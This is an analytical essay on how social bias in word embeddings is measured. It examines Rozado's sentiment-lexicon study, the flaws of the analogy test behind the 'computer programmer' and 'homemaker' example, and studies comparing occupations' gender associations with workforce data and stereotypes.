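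Rozado also tested whether his results depended on his choice of seed words. He removed a random 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the words from each pole, rebuilt the axes and repeated the analysis, 500 times for each percentage. Removing a quarter of the words left the results almost the same. Larger cuts often weakened the correlations but rarely reversed them. A single odd word is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The test could not show the effect of using a different kind of seed word, because removing "men" still leaves similar words such as "man".

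### Which way the positive words lean

With the Harvard lexicon, most of the embeddings placed positive words further towards women on most of the gender axes. Rozado calls gender bias "multifaceted and often reversed in polarity to what has been regularly reported". He notes two exceptions. On the axis built from first names, five of the seven embeddings were close to neutral. The Twitter embedding showed no overall gender lean, but it also had by far the lowest quality score of the seven, so its poor quality may explain the result as well as how people write on Twitter does.

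The average correlation between the different embeddings' results was 0.77, and Rozado infers that the associations are common to many kinds of text. But that figure covers all the axes, including wealth and looks, where every embedding had a strong bias in the same direction. It is weaker evidence that the gender results are consistent across embeddings.

Rozado describes the lean towards women as "mild", which presumably means it is smaller than the political leanings he calls "mild to moderate". For those, the preprint reports correlations that average 0.25 over the 17 lexicons for an axis from the far right to the far left, and 0.29 for an axis from influential conservatives to influential liberals.

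It helps to turn such correlations into odds. Suppose that half the words in a lexicon are positive and half are negative, which is roughly true of the Harvard one. If the rank correlation is r, then

chance that a random positive word lies further towards women than a random negative word = 0.5 + r/√3

With no correlation, a comparison has a 50 per cent chance of going the expected way. A correlation of 0.1 raises the chance to 56 per cent, and a correlation of 0.2 raises it to 62 per cent. A lean of this size is a real tendency across the vocabulary, but it is little help in predicting where any particular word lies.

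Rozado made his significance test stricter to account for the number of comparisons, which is 147 in the preprint (21 axes in each of seven embeddings). Even so, a correlation of about 0.07 would pass the stricter test, and a correlation that size corresponds to a chance of only 54 per cent.

Of the 17 lexicons, the small WEAT lexicon was the exception: it showed no association on the axis from "man" to "woman", while the others often showed a lean towards women. The preprint gives the WEAT results for every embedding as Pearson correlations, where a positive figure means that the pleasant words lean towards the second group named. Pearson correlations use the positions of the words as well as their order, but Rozado found that correlations based on order alone gave very similar results.

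| Axis | Average correlation | Lowest of the seven embeddings | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.22 |
| Male to female relatives | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Boy to girl | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Male to female first names | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| Old to young | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Poor to rich | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Ugly to beautiful | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

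Rozado attributes the WEAT lexicon's odd result to its small size, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. With only 50 words, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.28 or below -0.28 about one time in twenty. An average of 0.02 is therefore compatible with no lean, and also with the mild lean found using the large lexicons, so these 50 words are weak evidence that an embedding is balanced between men and women. His criticism does not affect the best-known gender results from WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues based on lists of words for careers, families, science and the arts rather than pleasant and unpleasant words.

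The axis from "masculine" to "feminine" has by far the largest gender correlation in the table, 0.52. Those seed words name qualities that people attribute to clothes, voices and perfume as well as to human beings, so pleasant words near "feminine" are weaker evidence about the treatment of women than pleasant words near "woman" would be. The correlations for wealth and looks are larger still, and whether a word stood for the rich or the beautiful mattered far more in these tests than whether it stood for men or women.

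The first-name axis may be the most relevant one for software that processes information about people. A search engine or a program that reads CVs processes "Mary" and "John" more often than "woman" and "man". On the Harvard lexicon, the result for names is nearly neutral. Women's names therefore have no general disadvantage in sentiment, which supports Rozado, but they also mostly lack the advantage that the other axes suggest. The lists of names are a bit rough. The preprint cuts names off after eight letters, which produces "Elizabet" and "Christop", and the female names include "Hope", "Faith" and "Grace". In an embedding that ignores capital letters, those three would if anything pull positive words towards women.

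### "Janitor", "plumber", "beggar" and "murderer"

Rozado points out that in most embeddings "janitor", "plumber", "beggar" and "murderer" lie nearer to words for men, just as "programmer" and "engineer" do. Someone who tested only the first four words could have reported a bias against men. A short list chosen by a researcher can support either conclusion, so Rozado infers that researchers have to test large and varied lists to find out whether a bias is systemic.

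The argument works well against anyone who cites a couple of prestigious jobs as proof that embeddings rank men above women. It applies less to Caliskan and colleagues, who took their word lists from existing psychological tests to avoid choosing the words themselves. But it also applies to Rozado, who picked his four words and gives no count of how many badly paid or disreputable occupations lean towards men and how many lean towards women. Any such count would have to include "cleaner", "maid" and "prostitute". The four words are enough to show that the earlier examples were selective, but only a full list of occupations could show whether embeddings associate higher-status work more with men or with women.

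"Janitor" and "plumber" are neutral job names, and they count against the claim that embeddings associate prestigious work with men. "Beggar" and "murderer" count against the broader claim that embeddings generally associate men with good things. The preprint mentioned only "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer", and Rozado added "plumber" for publication.

Another possible explanation for all six results is that each word refers to a person, and Bailey and colleagues found that general words for people lie nearer to words for men. If an embedding represents men as the default human beings, many words for kinds of people will lean towards men, including both "programmer" and "murderer". These associations need not reflect admiration for men or hostility towards them. But women would still be less closely associated with good jobs, as well as with negative words such as "murderer".

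Rozado's other claim, that only large sentiment lexicons can properly establish systemic bias, is harder to accept. A sentiment lexicon records whether a word is positive or negative, but much of the complaint about bias against women concerns which positive words are associated with them. "Lovely" and "brilliant", which are paired in one analogy, are both positive. If "lovely" moved a little towards women and "brilliant" moved equally far towards men, the correlation with sentiment would hardly change, yet the stereotype would be stronger. "Family" and "career" don't divide into a negative word and a positive one either, so an embedding can associate women with family and men with careers, as Caliskan and colleagues found, and still place positive words nearer to women overall.

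Rozado acknowledges that even a very long lexicon "can only probe specific regions of the bias space", and his data include an example. The Harvard lexicon showed no substantial bias against common nouns for African Americans, but many of the other lexicons showed a slight and consistent one. If a lexicon of thousands of positive and negative words can miss a bias in sentiment, it can certainly miss a bias in another kind of meaning. His results are good evidence against the idea that embeddings generally associate women with bad things, but they don't show that the particular associations with housework or nursing are harmless.

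### Suffering and bad character

Rozado points out a further weakness in his evidence. Sentiment lexicons often label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although the first word invites sympathy and the second invites hostility. Words for men might lie closer to negative words because newspapers report the deaths of soldiers and miners, or because the embedding associates men with words like "cruel". Only the second would mean that the embedding portrays men as bad, but the correlation is the same in both cases.

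Rozado used 3,872 pairs of opposites from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. He built an axis from each pair, such as the one from "unintelligent" to "intelligent", and measured its cosine similarity with the axes for social groups. For example, the axis from "paternal" to "maternal" points in nearly the same direction as the gender axis, while the axis from "centrifugal" to "centripetal" should be close to a right angle to it because that pair has little to do with gender. The pairs with the highest similarity show which contrasts in meaning go along with the contrast between two groups.

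In the political results, the conservative end was clearly associated with words such as "narrowminded", "intolerant", "uncompassionate" and "violent", which describe bad character rather than suffering. Rozado discusses this result at length, but he put the corresponding charts for gender in an appendix and did not discuss them in the article. He argues that embeddings depict conservatives as bad people, but not that they depict men that way. This gap is significant because a bias that consists mainly of words for injury and misfortune would be very different from prejudice.

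### One word for too many things

The claim that embeddings are biased against men depends on the field's rule that any unequal association counts as bias. Rozado writes that under this rule it is "an inescapable conclusion" that embeddings contain gender, class, age, religious and political biases. In the preprint, he considers the objection that men might really have worse characters than women on average, but answers that this is "beside the point" because the field also counts accurate associations between women and jobs as bias.

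He questions the rule itself. Embeddings contain much accurate information about the world. In the Google News embedding, countries' positions on a poor-to-rich axis correlate with their economic output, and car brands' positions on a price axis correlate with what the cars cost. Occupations' positions on the gender axis correlate strongly with the share of women who worked in them in the United States in 2015. Few people would call the first two correlations bias against poor countries or cheap cars. The preprint describes a shift in how researchers use the word "bias", from predictions that depart from the true rates to output that departs from a result someone considers desirable, such as equal outcomes for all groups.

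Rozado wants researchers to use several terms where they now use only "bias". One would describe models that simply reflect real differences between groups, and another would describe the serious case in which a program discriminates because it has modelled the relevant facts badly. He also wants to distinguish programs that treat individuals equally from programs that give up equal treatment to achieve equal results for groups. His example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, which can apply the same rule to everyone and still be called biased because its results differ between groups.

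People who say that embeddings are biased against women face a dilemma. If any unequal association counts as bias, then the negative words near men are evidence of bias against men. If only false associations count, "murderer" is no longer a bias against men, because most murderers are men, but "nurse" and "engineer" largely cease to be biases against women for the same reason. Critics can avoid the dilemma by defining bias as harm, as Blodgett and colleagues recommend, but then they have to show that software harms women, and distances between words are not enough to show that.

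The same demand applies to Rozado. He says his results matter because larger systems use embeddings to profile people on social media, among other things, but he did not test any such system. He is also less consistent about the definition of bias than he asks others to be. He calls it "perhaps debatable" whether the negative words near old age, modest means and plain looks are bias, since most people fear death and would like to be rich and attractive. He asks when an ordinary human preference becomes an instrument of discrimination, and that question applies equally to the negative words near men.

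### Why researchers looked at women

Rozado suspects that the literature is one-sided partly because of the politics of the researchers who wrote it. Democratic faculty greatly outnumber Republicans at most elite American universities. He cites research indicating that liberals are especially alert to discrimination against women and ethnic minorities, and that scientists' own biases influence what they choose to study and how they interpret it. Researchers with similar views could therefore have shared a blind spot.

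Rozado presents his political explanation as a conjecture, and he admits that it doesn't explain one of his own findings. Researchers had also paid little attention to bias against Muslims, although a liberal academy should have been as interested in that as in bias against women. He also offers two explanations that don't involve politics. Later researchers may have followed the first well-known papers, which happened to be about gender. Embeddings also capture gender unusually well, so associations with gender are easier to find than associations with class or politics. These explanations seem at least as plausible as the political one. Rozado collected no information about the views of the people who wrote the 28 papers, so his survey can't show which explanation is right.

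Rozado was more confident in the preprint, where he wrote that concern about bias against women was "probably exaggerated" and that systemic bias against women in embeddings did not exist. In the published article, he calls the concern "perhaps overstated" and says he cannot prove why researchers overlooked the other biases. He adds that he is "almost certainly infused with biases himself" and recommends that researchers with opposing views work together.

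No direct reply to the article has turned up. Exaly's *Citation Report*, a partial list from 2024 of works that cite it, contains no title that reads like a rebuttal. The list includes the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, a tool for exploring biases in embeddings, and a later paper by Rozado on the political biases of ChatGPT. The best tests of his claims come from researchers who were mostly studying other questions.

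## Whether the programmer and homemaker analogy holds up

The best-known evidence that embeddings are biased against women is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", from the title of a paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Later researchers pointed out that standard analogy software could not have given "computer programmer" as the answer for women, because a rule in the code forbids it. They are right, but the analogy is a poor test of bias with or without that rule, so the criticism does not show that the embedding is neutral.

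### The arithmetic and its hidden rule

The method comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), one of the papers that introduced word2vec. To complete "man is to king as woman is to X", a program calculates

king − man + woman

and searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Subtracting "man" from "king" should leave something like royalty, and adding "woman" should then lead to "queen". If all vectors have length 1, this amounts to giving every word w in the vocabulary a score and picking the highest:

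score(w) = cos(w, king) + cos(w, woman) − cos(w, man)

The best answer is a word that is close to "king" and closer to "woman" than to "man". A common variant multiplies and divides the cosines instead of adding and subtracting them, so that one large cosine can't dominate the score.

Some invented numbers show what happens when "computer programmer" takes the place of "king".

| Candidate | Cosine with "computer programmer" | Cosine with "woman" | Cosine with "man" | Score |
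|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer programmer | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| homemaker | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| web designer | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

"Computer programmer" has by far the highest score because every word has a cosine of 1 with itself. Programmers avoid such useless answers with a rule that the 2013 paper gives in brackets: "we discard the input question words during this search". Once "computer programmer" is excluded, "homemaker" has the highest score in the table.

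The rule against answering with a word from the question suits the method's original purpose. The 2013 paper tested embeddings on 19,544 questions about things like capital cities and plurals, and the right answer was always a new word. The rule fails when the right answer is a repeat. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to X", where the rule excludes "white". "Man is to doctor as woman is to X" has the same problem, since the fair answer is presumably "doctor".

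### What happens without the rule

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, found the rule in the original word2vec code, the popular library gensim and the code of Bolukbasi and colleagues. They removed it and repeated three well-known queries on the Google News embedding. They also tried the pair-finding method that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for their 150 analogies, first with its original settings and then without its restrictions. The addition and multiplication methods gave identical answers, so they share columns here.

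| Query | Addition or multiplication, with the rule | Addition or multiplication, without it | Pair-finding, original settings | Pair-finding, restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| He is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

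Without the rule that stops the code from returning a word already in the analogy, both standard methods gave the woman the same job as the man every time. Nissim and colleagues conclude that it is "not exactly fair" to call an embedding biased for failing to return "doctor" when the code prevents it. Even with the rule, the standard method completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "gynecologist", not the often-quoted "nurse". It returns "nurse" only when "he" and "she" replace "man" and "woman".

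The title example came from the standard addition method. The paper's own pair-finding method could not have produced it, because its vocabulary stopped at the 50,000 most frequent entries and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. The example is also not among the 150 pairs that crowd workers rated. Bolukbasi and colleagues say in their introduction that it came from simple vector arithmetic, and they explain in an appendix that this arithmetic often leads back to the input word, which is why the definition excludes that word. But a reader could easily assume that the title example was the most striking result of the paper's own method.

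With its restrictions lifted, the pair-finding method still returned "nurse" and "schoolteacher", both stereotypically female jobs. These results are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the method is practically unable to repeat an input even without the restrictions. A job paired with itself has no direction to compare with the one from "he" to "she", so it scores zero. No version of the method could have listed "she is to doctor as he is to doctor" among its best pairs.

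### Thresholds and vocabularies

The pair-finding method also depends on the maximum distance allowed between two words, a threshold that Bolukbasi and colleagues set at 1 because they found that this "often works well in practice". Nissim and colleagues varied the threshold and the size of the vocabulary for "man is to doctor as woman is to X":

| Vocabulary | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
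|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most frequent entries | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| Everything | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

A threshold of 0.8 allows only words whose cosine with "doctor" is at least 0.68, which favours near-duplicates like "doctors". A threshold of 1.2 lowers the minimum to 0.28 and allows words that are barely related. Using the same embedding and formula, someone could therefore choose a threshold that gives "nurse" to show bias or one that gives "doctors" to deny it. There is no correct threshold, because nobody has a list of right answers for queries like this one.

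"Gynecologist" may not be a biased answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Nissim and colleagues note that the standard method's ten best answers included "gynecologist", "obstetrician" and "midwife", whose patients are women. When they asked for the word that relates to "dog" as "doctor" relates to "man", without the rule, they got "veterinarian". The query may therefore reflect who receives the treatment as well as who gives it.

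### Choosing what to ask and what to report

People usually complete the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to X" and seldom swap "man" and "woman". The two queries give different answers, and Nissim and colleagues suspect that people choose the first because they expect a biased result. Researchers can also look down the list of answers until they find an offensive one.

Nissim and colleagues' main example is a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. The paper was prominent enough that the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed its analogies in a speech. Its first version reported that black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police, but Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the query backwards. The actual result was that Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police. They corrected the mistake, but the later versions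 had other problems. When Nissim and colleagues ran the second version's six analogies through the addition method without the rule, the input word ranked above the reported answer in five of them. In the third version, the reported answer to one query about Muslims was "warzone", which ranked 7,172nd on average.

These examples support Rozado's complaint that researchers can find whatever bias they look for if they choose the words themselves. Nissim and colleagues recommend publishing all the top answers rather than one picked from the list. This would help, but researchers would still have to decide which queries to run.

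### Why "doctor" does not show neutrality

The result "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" does not prove that the embedding treats doctors equally, because without the rule against repeating a word from the question, the method also fails on ordinary questions unrelated to stereotypes. On the 2013 test set, Nissim and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 for the addition method and from 0.75 to 0.47 for the multiplication method. Most of the new errors were repeats such as "man is to king as woman is to king", which does not show that the embedding fails to associate kings with men.

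Other researchers found the same thing in other embeddings. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without the rule against returning the question's own words, the method returned the third word, such as "king" in "man is to woman as king is to what", in 93 per cent of cases. For GloVe, Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, reported that accuracy fell from 72 to 19 per cent when the rule was removed. If a method repeats the input nine times out of ten whatever the subject, a repeated "doctor" is very weak evidence of gender bias.

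The scores explain why. For another word to beat "doctor", its advantage in gender has to outweigh its distance in meaning:

(lean of w towards "woman") − (lean of "doctor" towards "woman") > 1 − cos(w, doctor)

Here a word's lean is its cosine with "woman" minus its cosine with "man". In the invented table, "homemaker" clearly leans female and "computer programmer" leans slightly male, but "homemaker" can't win because it gains only 0.24 in lean and loses 0.55 in closeness. Much the same is true of real occupations. Two occupations on opposite sides, each with the average overlap of 0.08 with the gender direction, would differ in lean by about 0.16 at most, so the second would need a cosine of at least 0.84 with the first to replace it. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports an average cosine of only 0.62 for 550 closely related pairs such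 as "apple" and "apples". An embedding could be considerably more biased than this one and still return "doctor".

Researchers have disagreed about why the analogy arithmetic goes wrong. Rogers and colleagues thought that the difference between two similar words' vectors is too small to move the result away from the input word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured these differences and found that they were about as long as the word vectors themselves. However, the differences for two related pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, point in only loosely similar directions, so adding one pair's difference to a word from the other pair moves the result away from the input without bringing it close enough to the right answer.

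Fournier and colleagues also devised a better test, which measures whether the differences for real pairs are more parallel than those for shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing and China–Paris. A score of 1 means the real pairs are perfectly distinguishable from the shuffled ones, and 0.5 is chance. For word endings, such as plurals and past tenses, the Google News embedding scored 0.85. Without the rule, the standard method was right on only 10 per cent of the same kind of question. So an embedding can contain a regular pattern that the standard method almost completely misses without the rule, and the method could miss a gender stereotype in the same way.

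The restricted method has the opposite fault, since it can return an answer that has nothing to do with gender. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* gives the example "man is to apple as woman is to X", for which the top answer is "apples". Once the rule has excluded the input, the method often returns the nearest remaining word. With plurals, Linzen got 70 per cent of the answers right by ignoring the first pair of words and taking the nearest neighbour of the third, and 45 per cent right by moving in the opposite direction to the analogy. A 2025 review, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, still lists this dependence on closeness among the method's known problems.

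The rule that excludes input words explains why the answer was not "computer programmer", but not why the next best word was "homemaker" rather than another technical job. "Homemaker" is not a near-duplicate of "computer programmer", as "apples" is of "apple", so gender probably helped it rank first. The single answer in the paper's title doesn't show how much gender contributed, but a researcher could measure this by listing the nearest neighbours of "computer programmer" and checking how far "homemaker" rises or falls when "man" and "woman" swap places.

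### Evidence that does not need analogies

Ranking occupations from "she" to "he" does not involve searching for a best match, excluding any word or setting a distance threshold. The position of "homemaker" at the female end therefore does not depend on completing an analogy.

*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* objects that researchers merely assume that the difference between "man" and "woman" represents gender, a criticism of the analogy that could apply to the axis too. Bolukbasi and colleagues did test this assumption. They asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "menswear" and "waitress", and took the 50 most common suggestions for each gender. Checking whether each word was closer to "she" or "he" identified the right gender for 92 per cent of them, and using "woman" and "man" did so for 90 per cent. The difference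 between "man" and "woman" is evidently a decent measure of gender, even though adding it to another word rarely produces the right answer.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found gender bias without using analogies or, in the main step, the gender axis. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the Google News embedding, leaving out words like "mother", and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' gender associations with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and with 92.5 per cent accuracy in a version from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender component. In that version, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". These were the 1,000 most extreme of about 26,000 words, so the result is weak evidence about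 the typical word, but it is hard to attribute to the analogy code. Gonen and Goldberg call gender analogies "party tricks" and consider links between words like "nurse" and "receptionist" a more likely source of discrimination.

Nissim and colleagues write that "embeddings do encode human biases" and that the issue deserves the field's full attention, but they argue that analogies may have exaggerated some biases while hiding others. Their paper therefore supports Rozado's criticism of hand-picked examples, but not his view that concern about women is overstated. It also does not address whether positive words lie nearer to words for women. Without the programmer and homemaker analogy, the argument about women and work has to rest on the occupations as a whole and on what their positions along the gender axis mean.

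## Whether the job pattern reflects prestige, stereotype or the workforce

"Engineer" could lie nearer to words for men for three reasons, which can all be true at once. Writers may associate men with respected work, whatever the job. Most engineers are men, so text about engineers may be mostly about men. Or people may think of engineering as even more of a man's job than it is, and write accordingly. A general link between men and respected work would support the complaint that embeddings rank men above women. If the positions only reflect who does which job, a defender can call them accurate.

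In the Google News embedding, women's share of an occupation accounts for about half the variation in its gender association, and popular stereotypes seem to account for a good part of the rest. The evidence on prestige is more mixed.

### What each explanation predicts

Four occupations help distinguish these explanations. In the United States, most janitors and judges are men, as are nearly all plumbers, while most nurses are women. People look up to judges and respect nurses, but janitors have little prestige.

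| Word | If prestige explains the pattern | If the workforce does | If stereotype adds to the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| janitor | towards women | towards men | further towards men than the share of male janitors suggests |
| plumber | near the middle or towards women | far towards men | hardly any further, since nearly all plumbers are men |
| nurse | near the middle | far towards women | further still |
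| judge | far towards men | somewhat towards men | further towards men than the share of male judges suggests |

Rozado found "janitor" and "plumber" nearer to men in most embeddings, which fits the workforce and counts against prestige as the explanation. For the other two words, the best evidence comes from *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018), which compared occupations' gender associations with American census data. The 2017 preprint of the same title lists more of the individual results. In the Google News embedding, "nurse" was among the occupations most associated with women, and the association was stronger than the share of nurses who are women would suggest.

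"Judge" was also closer to women than the share of women among judges would suggest, which none of the three explanations predicts. But in an embedding trained on books from the 1990s, "judge" was one of the ten most male occupations, so the result depends on the training text. Overall, the gender makeup of the workforce explains these four words best and prestige explains them worst.

### Why a few occupations cannot settle the matter

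Anyone who thinks that embeddings link men with respected work is claiming a correlation, and a correlation allows exceptions. Suppose that prestige and gender association both follow a bell curve across occupations and have a correlation of r with each other. Then

chance that an occupation goes against the tendency = arccos(r) / π

An exception here is an occupation that has above-average prestige but lies further than average towards women, or has below-average prestige but lies further than average towards men. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 per cent of occupations are exceptions, and with a correlation of 0.5, a third are. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored 327 occupations, so a correlation of 0.5 would leave about 109 exceptions, far more than the two Rozado needed.

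"Janitor" and "plumber" therefore show only that any link with prestige is imperfect, and "programmer" and "engineer" are equally weak evidence that such a link exists.

Garg and colleagues' longer lists from the Google News embedding are more informative. The male end had five manual trades (carpenter, mechanic, mason, blacksmith and shoemaker) and four professions (architect, engineer, mathematician and physicist). The female end had nurse, midwife, librarian, teacher and designer, but also housekeeper, cashier, weaver and dancer. Both ends therefore include high-status and low-status work, as did the extreme occupations in Bolukbasi and colleagues' lists. The mix is slightly uneven, because nothing at the female end has the standing of a physicist or an architect, and the lower-status jobs at the male end are mostly skilled trades.

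The pattern is clearer in older books. The preprint also ranks occupations in embeddings of American text from each decade of the twentieth century. In the 1910s, the male end consisted of mathematician, soldier, architect, surveyor, administrator, lawyer, judge, scientist, author and economist. The female end included nurse, attendant, housekeeper, cashier, cook and porter. "Janitor" was among the ten most female occupations in the 1930s, 1940s and 1960s, as the prestige explanation predicts and contrary to what Rozado found in modern text. By the 1990s, however, "physician", "doctor" and "dentist" had joined "housekeeper" at the female end.

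Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into single words in these rankings, which are noisy. Jobs in the older embeddings also leaned male on average, so "janitor" may have been closer to men than to women even when it ranked among the most female occupations. The lists make a link with prestige plausible for older books, but they show only the ends of the rankings, so they cannot establish the correlation across all occupations.

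### How closely embeddings follow the workforce

Garg and colleagues measured gender association by distance. With all vectors at length 1, they calculated for each occupation w

gender association = distance from w to the male average − distance from w to the female average

The result is positive if the word lies nearer to the average for women. Each average combines 20 words, such as "he" and "father" or "she" and "mother". Distance and cosine similarity give nearly the same results, with a correlation of 0.998 for occupations in the Google News embedding.

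They then compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in 2015. In the preprint, which covers 66 occupations, women's share explained 46 per cent of the variance in gender association (a correlation of 0.68). The journal article measures the workforce on a different scale and gives 50 per cent.

The preprint's fitted line makes the relationship more concrete. It uses log odds, the logarithm of women's share divided by men's share:

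log odds = 19.1 × gender association − 0.09

An occupation with no gender association can be expected to be about 48 per cent female. The expected share is about 70 per cent for an occupation that leans 0.05 towards women and about 26 per cent for one that leans 0.05 towards men. Occupations evenly split between men and women therefore had almost no gender association in this embedding, although the article's more precise estimate gives them a very small lean towards men. If news writers linked men with paid work in general, these occupations should have leaned clearly towards men.

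Among professional occupations alone, such as judge, engineer, nurse and librarian, women's share explained 60 per cent of the variance. That list includes few manual jobs, so the workforce result cannot come mainly from a contrast between professional and manual work.

The figure of about half does not hold for all embeddings. When Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison with two GloVe embeddings, women's share of each occupation explained only 13 per cent of the variance in the one trained on web pages and 9 per cent in the one trained on Wikipedia and news. These results are hard to reconcile with Caliskan and colleagues' finding that a GloVe embedding of web pages followed the workforce closely, though they used a different measure and a different list of jobs. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupations with British employment statistics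 and found a correlation of 0.57, which means that employment explained about a third of the variance.

In the embeddings of older text, women's share explained at least 12 per cent of the variance in every decade. But Garg and colleagues also found that jobs with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to men in every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which they call an additional bias against women. The masculine default would produce the same result, because an author may well use "he" for a surveyor whose sex is not specified.

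### Stereotype beyond the workforce

The gender makeup of the workforce leaves about half of the variation in the Google News embedding unexplained. Some of that must be noise, and some comes from words with several meanings. "Secretary" leaned strongly towards men relative to its workforce, presumably because news articles often use the word for cabinet ministers. But many of the other differences look like exaggerated stereotypes. "Mechanic", "carpenter", "architect" and "economist" lay further towards men than expected from their workforces, and "nurse", "housekeeper", "librarian" and "dancer" lay further towards women. "Sailor" is an exception, because it lay further towards women than expected.

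"Janitor" was also more strongly associated with men than the gender makeup of its workforce suggests. This partly supports Rozado, because the workforce alone does not explain why a low-status job is associated with men. Prestige is also an unlikely explanation for this word, since the job's low prestige would shift it towards women.

Garg and colleagues tested stereotype directly, using the crowd workers' ratings of occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Both ratings and census figures were available for 44 occupations. In the preprint, the ratings explained 66 per cent of the variance in gender association, while women's share of each occupation explained 41 per cent.

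In the preprint, Garg and colleagues then put both predictors into one regression, which estimates how much each contributes when the other stays fixed. The stereotype ratings still predicted gender association (p below 0.00001), but women's share no longer did (p above 0.2). They conclude that the embedding is "more closely aligned with human stereotypes than with actual occupation participation".

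A regression on 44 occupations can't support much more than that, because the two predictors overlap heavily. People base their stereotypes about jobs partly on who does them. The preprint's figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the stereotype ratings and women's share of each occupation, so only about 36 per cent of the variation in either is independent of the other. The estimates are about as precise as they would be with 16 occupations and unrelated predictors. In such a small sample, a p-value above 0.2 is compatible with either no separate contribution from the workforce or a modest one.

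The comparison also favours the ratings. Crowd workers judged the same words that are in the embedding, whereas Garg and colleagues had to match census categories to single words by hand. They counted chemists under both "chemist" and "scientist", for instance, and merged chemical and electrical engineers into "engineer". They also compared American figures for 2015 with news articles from earlier years. In a regression that includes both measures, errors like these make the workforce look less important and the ratings more important, because the ratings carry much of the same information.

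Even with perfect data, the regression would also be unable to distinguish an embedding that contains prejudice from one that contains roughly correct beliefs about who does what. The workforce presumably affects text through what writers see and believe. If people notice that most carpenters are men, come to think of carpenters as men and write about them that way, then holding people's beliefs constant removes the workforce's effect, even though the workforce shaped those beliefs.

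The journal article drops the joint regression from its main text and keeps a simpler test. Garg and colleagues used the gender makeup of each occupation's workforce to predict its gender association in the embedding and, separately, its stereotype rating. They then checked whether the errors in the two predictions were correlated. The correlation was 0.65 in the preprint and 0.81 in the article. So where the embedding departs from the workforce, it tends to depart in the direction of popular stereotypes. This is good evidence that the Google News embedding reflects more than the makeup of the workforce, though errors in the census matching could produce part of the correlation.

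### Prestige in text and in pay

Word embeddings represent the prestige of occupations, which they must do to link prestige with gender. Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas (2020), in *The presence of occupational structure in online texts based on word embedding*, looked for the main dimensions along which the vectors of occupations differ. One closely matched a standard index of occupational status based on education and income, although they had not used that index in the analysis. Knowledge and power seemed to organize this dimension, but wages did not. The match was imperfect because a job's position also depends on the subjects that surround it in text, such as crime for the word "lawyer".

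*The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work* (Jiang, 2025) examined how prestige and gender association change together. Jiang trained a separate embedding for each decade from 1900 to 2019 on 127 billion words of American English, and placed up to 238 occupations on a gender axis and four other scales: general prestige (with seed words like "esteemed" and "lowly"), potency ("powerful" and "powerless"), moral worth ("honest" and "dishonest") and liveliness ("active" and "inactive").

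When an occupation became more associated with women, it tended to lose potency and general prestige but not moral worth or liveliness. In a collection of fiction, magazines, newspapers and scripts, a typical shift towards women went with a loss of 0.01 in potency and 0.007 in prestige. The article describes both losses as 28 per cent of a standard deviation, which is right for potency, but the prestige loss works out at about 19 per cent. The losses were somewhat smaller in a much larger collection of books. Jiang also tested whether occupations lose prestige first and become associated with women afterwards, and found weaker evidence for this.

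Comparing occupations within the same decade addresses the question about "engineer" and "janitor" more directly. In every decade from the 1900s to the 2000s, occupations nearer to words for women had lower general prestige and potency in the text, and the gap was widest in the 1900s. The prestige explanation predicts this correlation, which is based on a much longer list of jobs than Rozado's.

However, both measurements come from the same vectors, and the two axes may overlap. If vectors pointed in random directions, the correlation between words' positions on two axes would equal the cosine between the axes, so a cosine of 0.2 would produce a correlation of about 0.2 whichever occupations were measured. Overlap is a real risk because one of Jiang's seed words for prestige is "honorable", which heads the list of male adjectives that Garg and colleagues published for the Google News embedding,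 and potency relies on "strong", the most male trait in the study by Charlesworth and colleagues. Jiang acknowledges that embeddings link gender and symbolic value "by construction".

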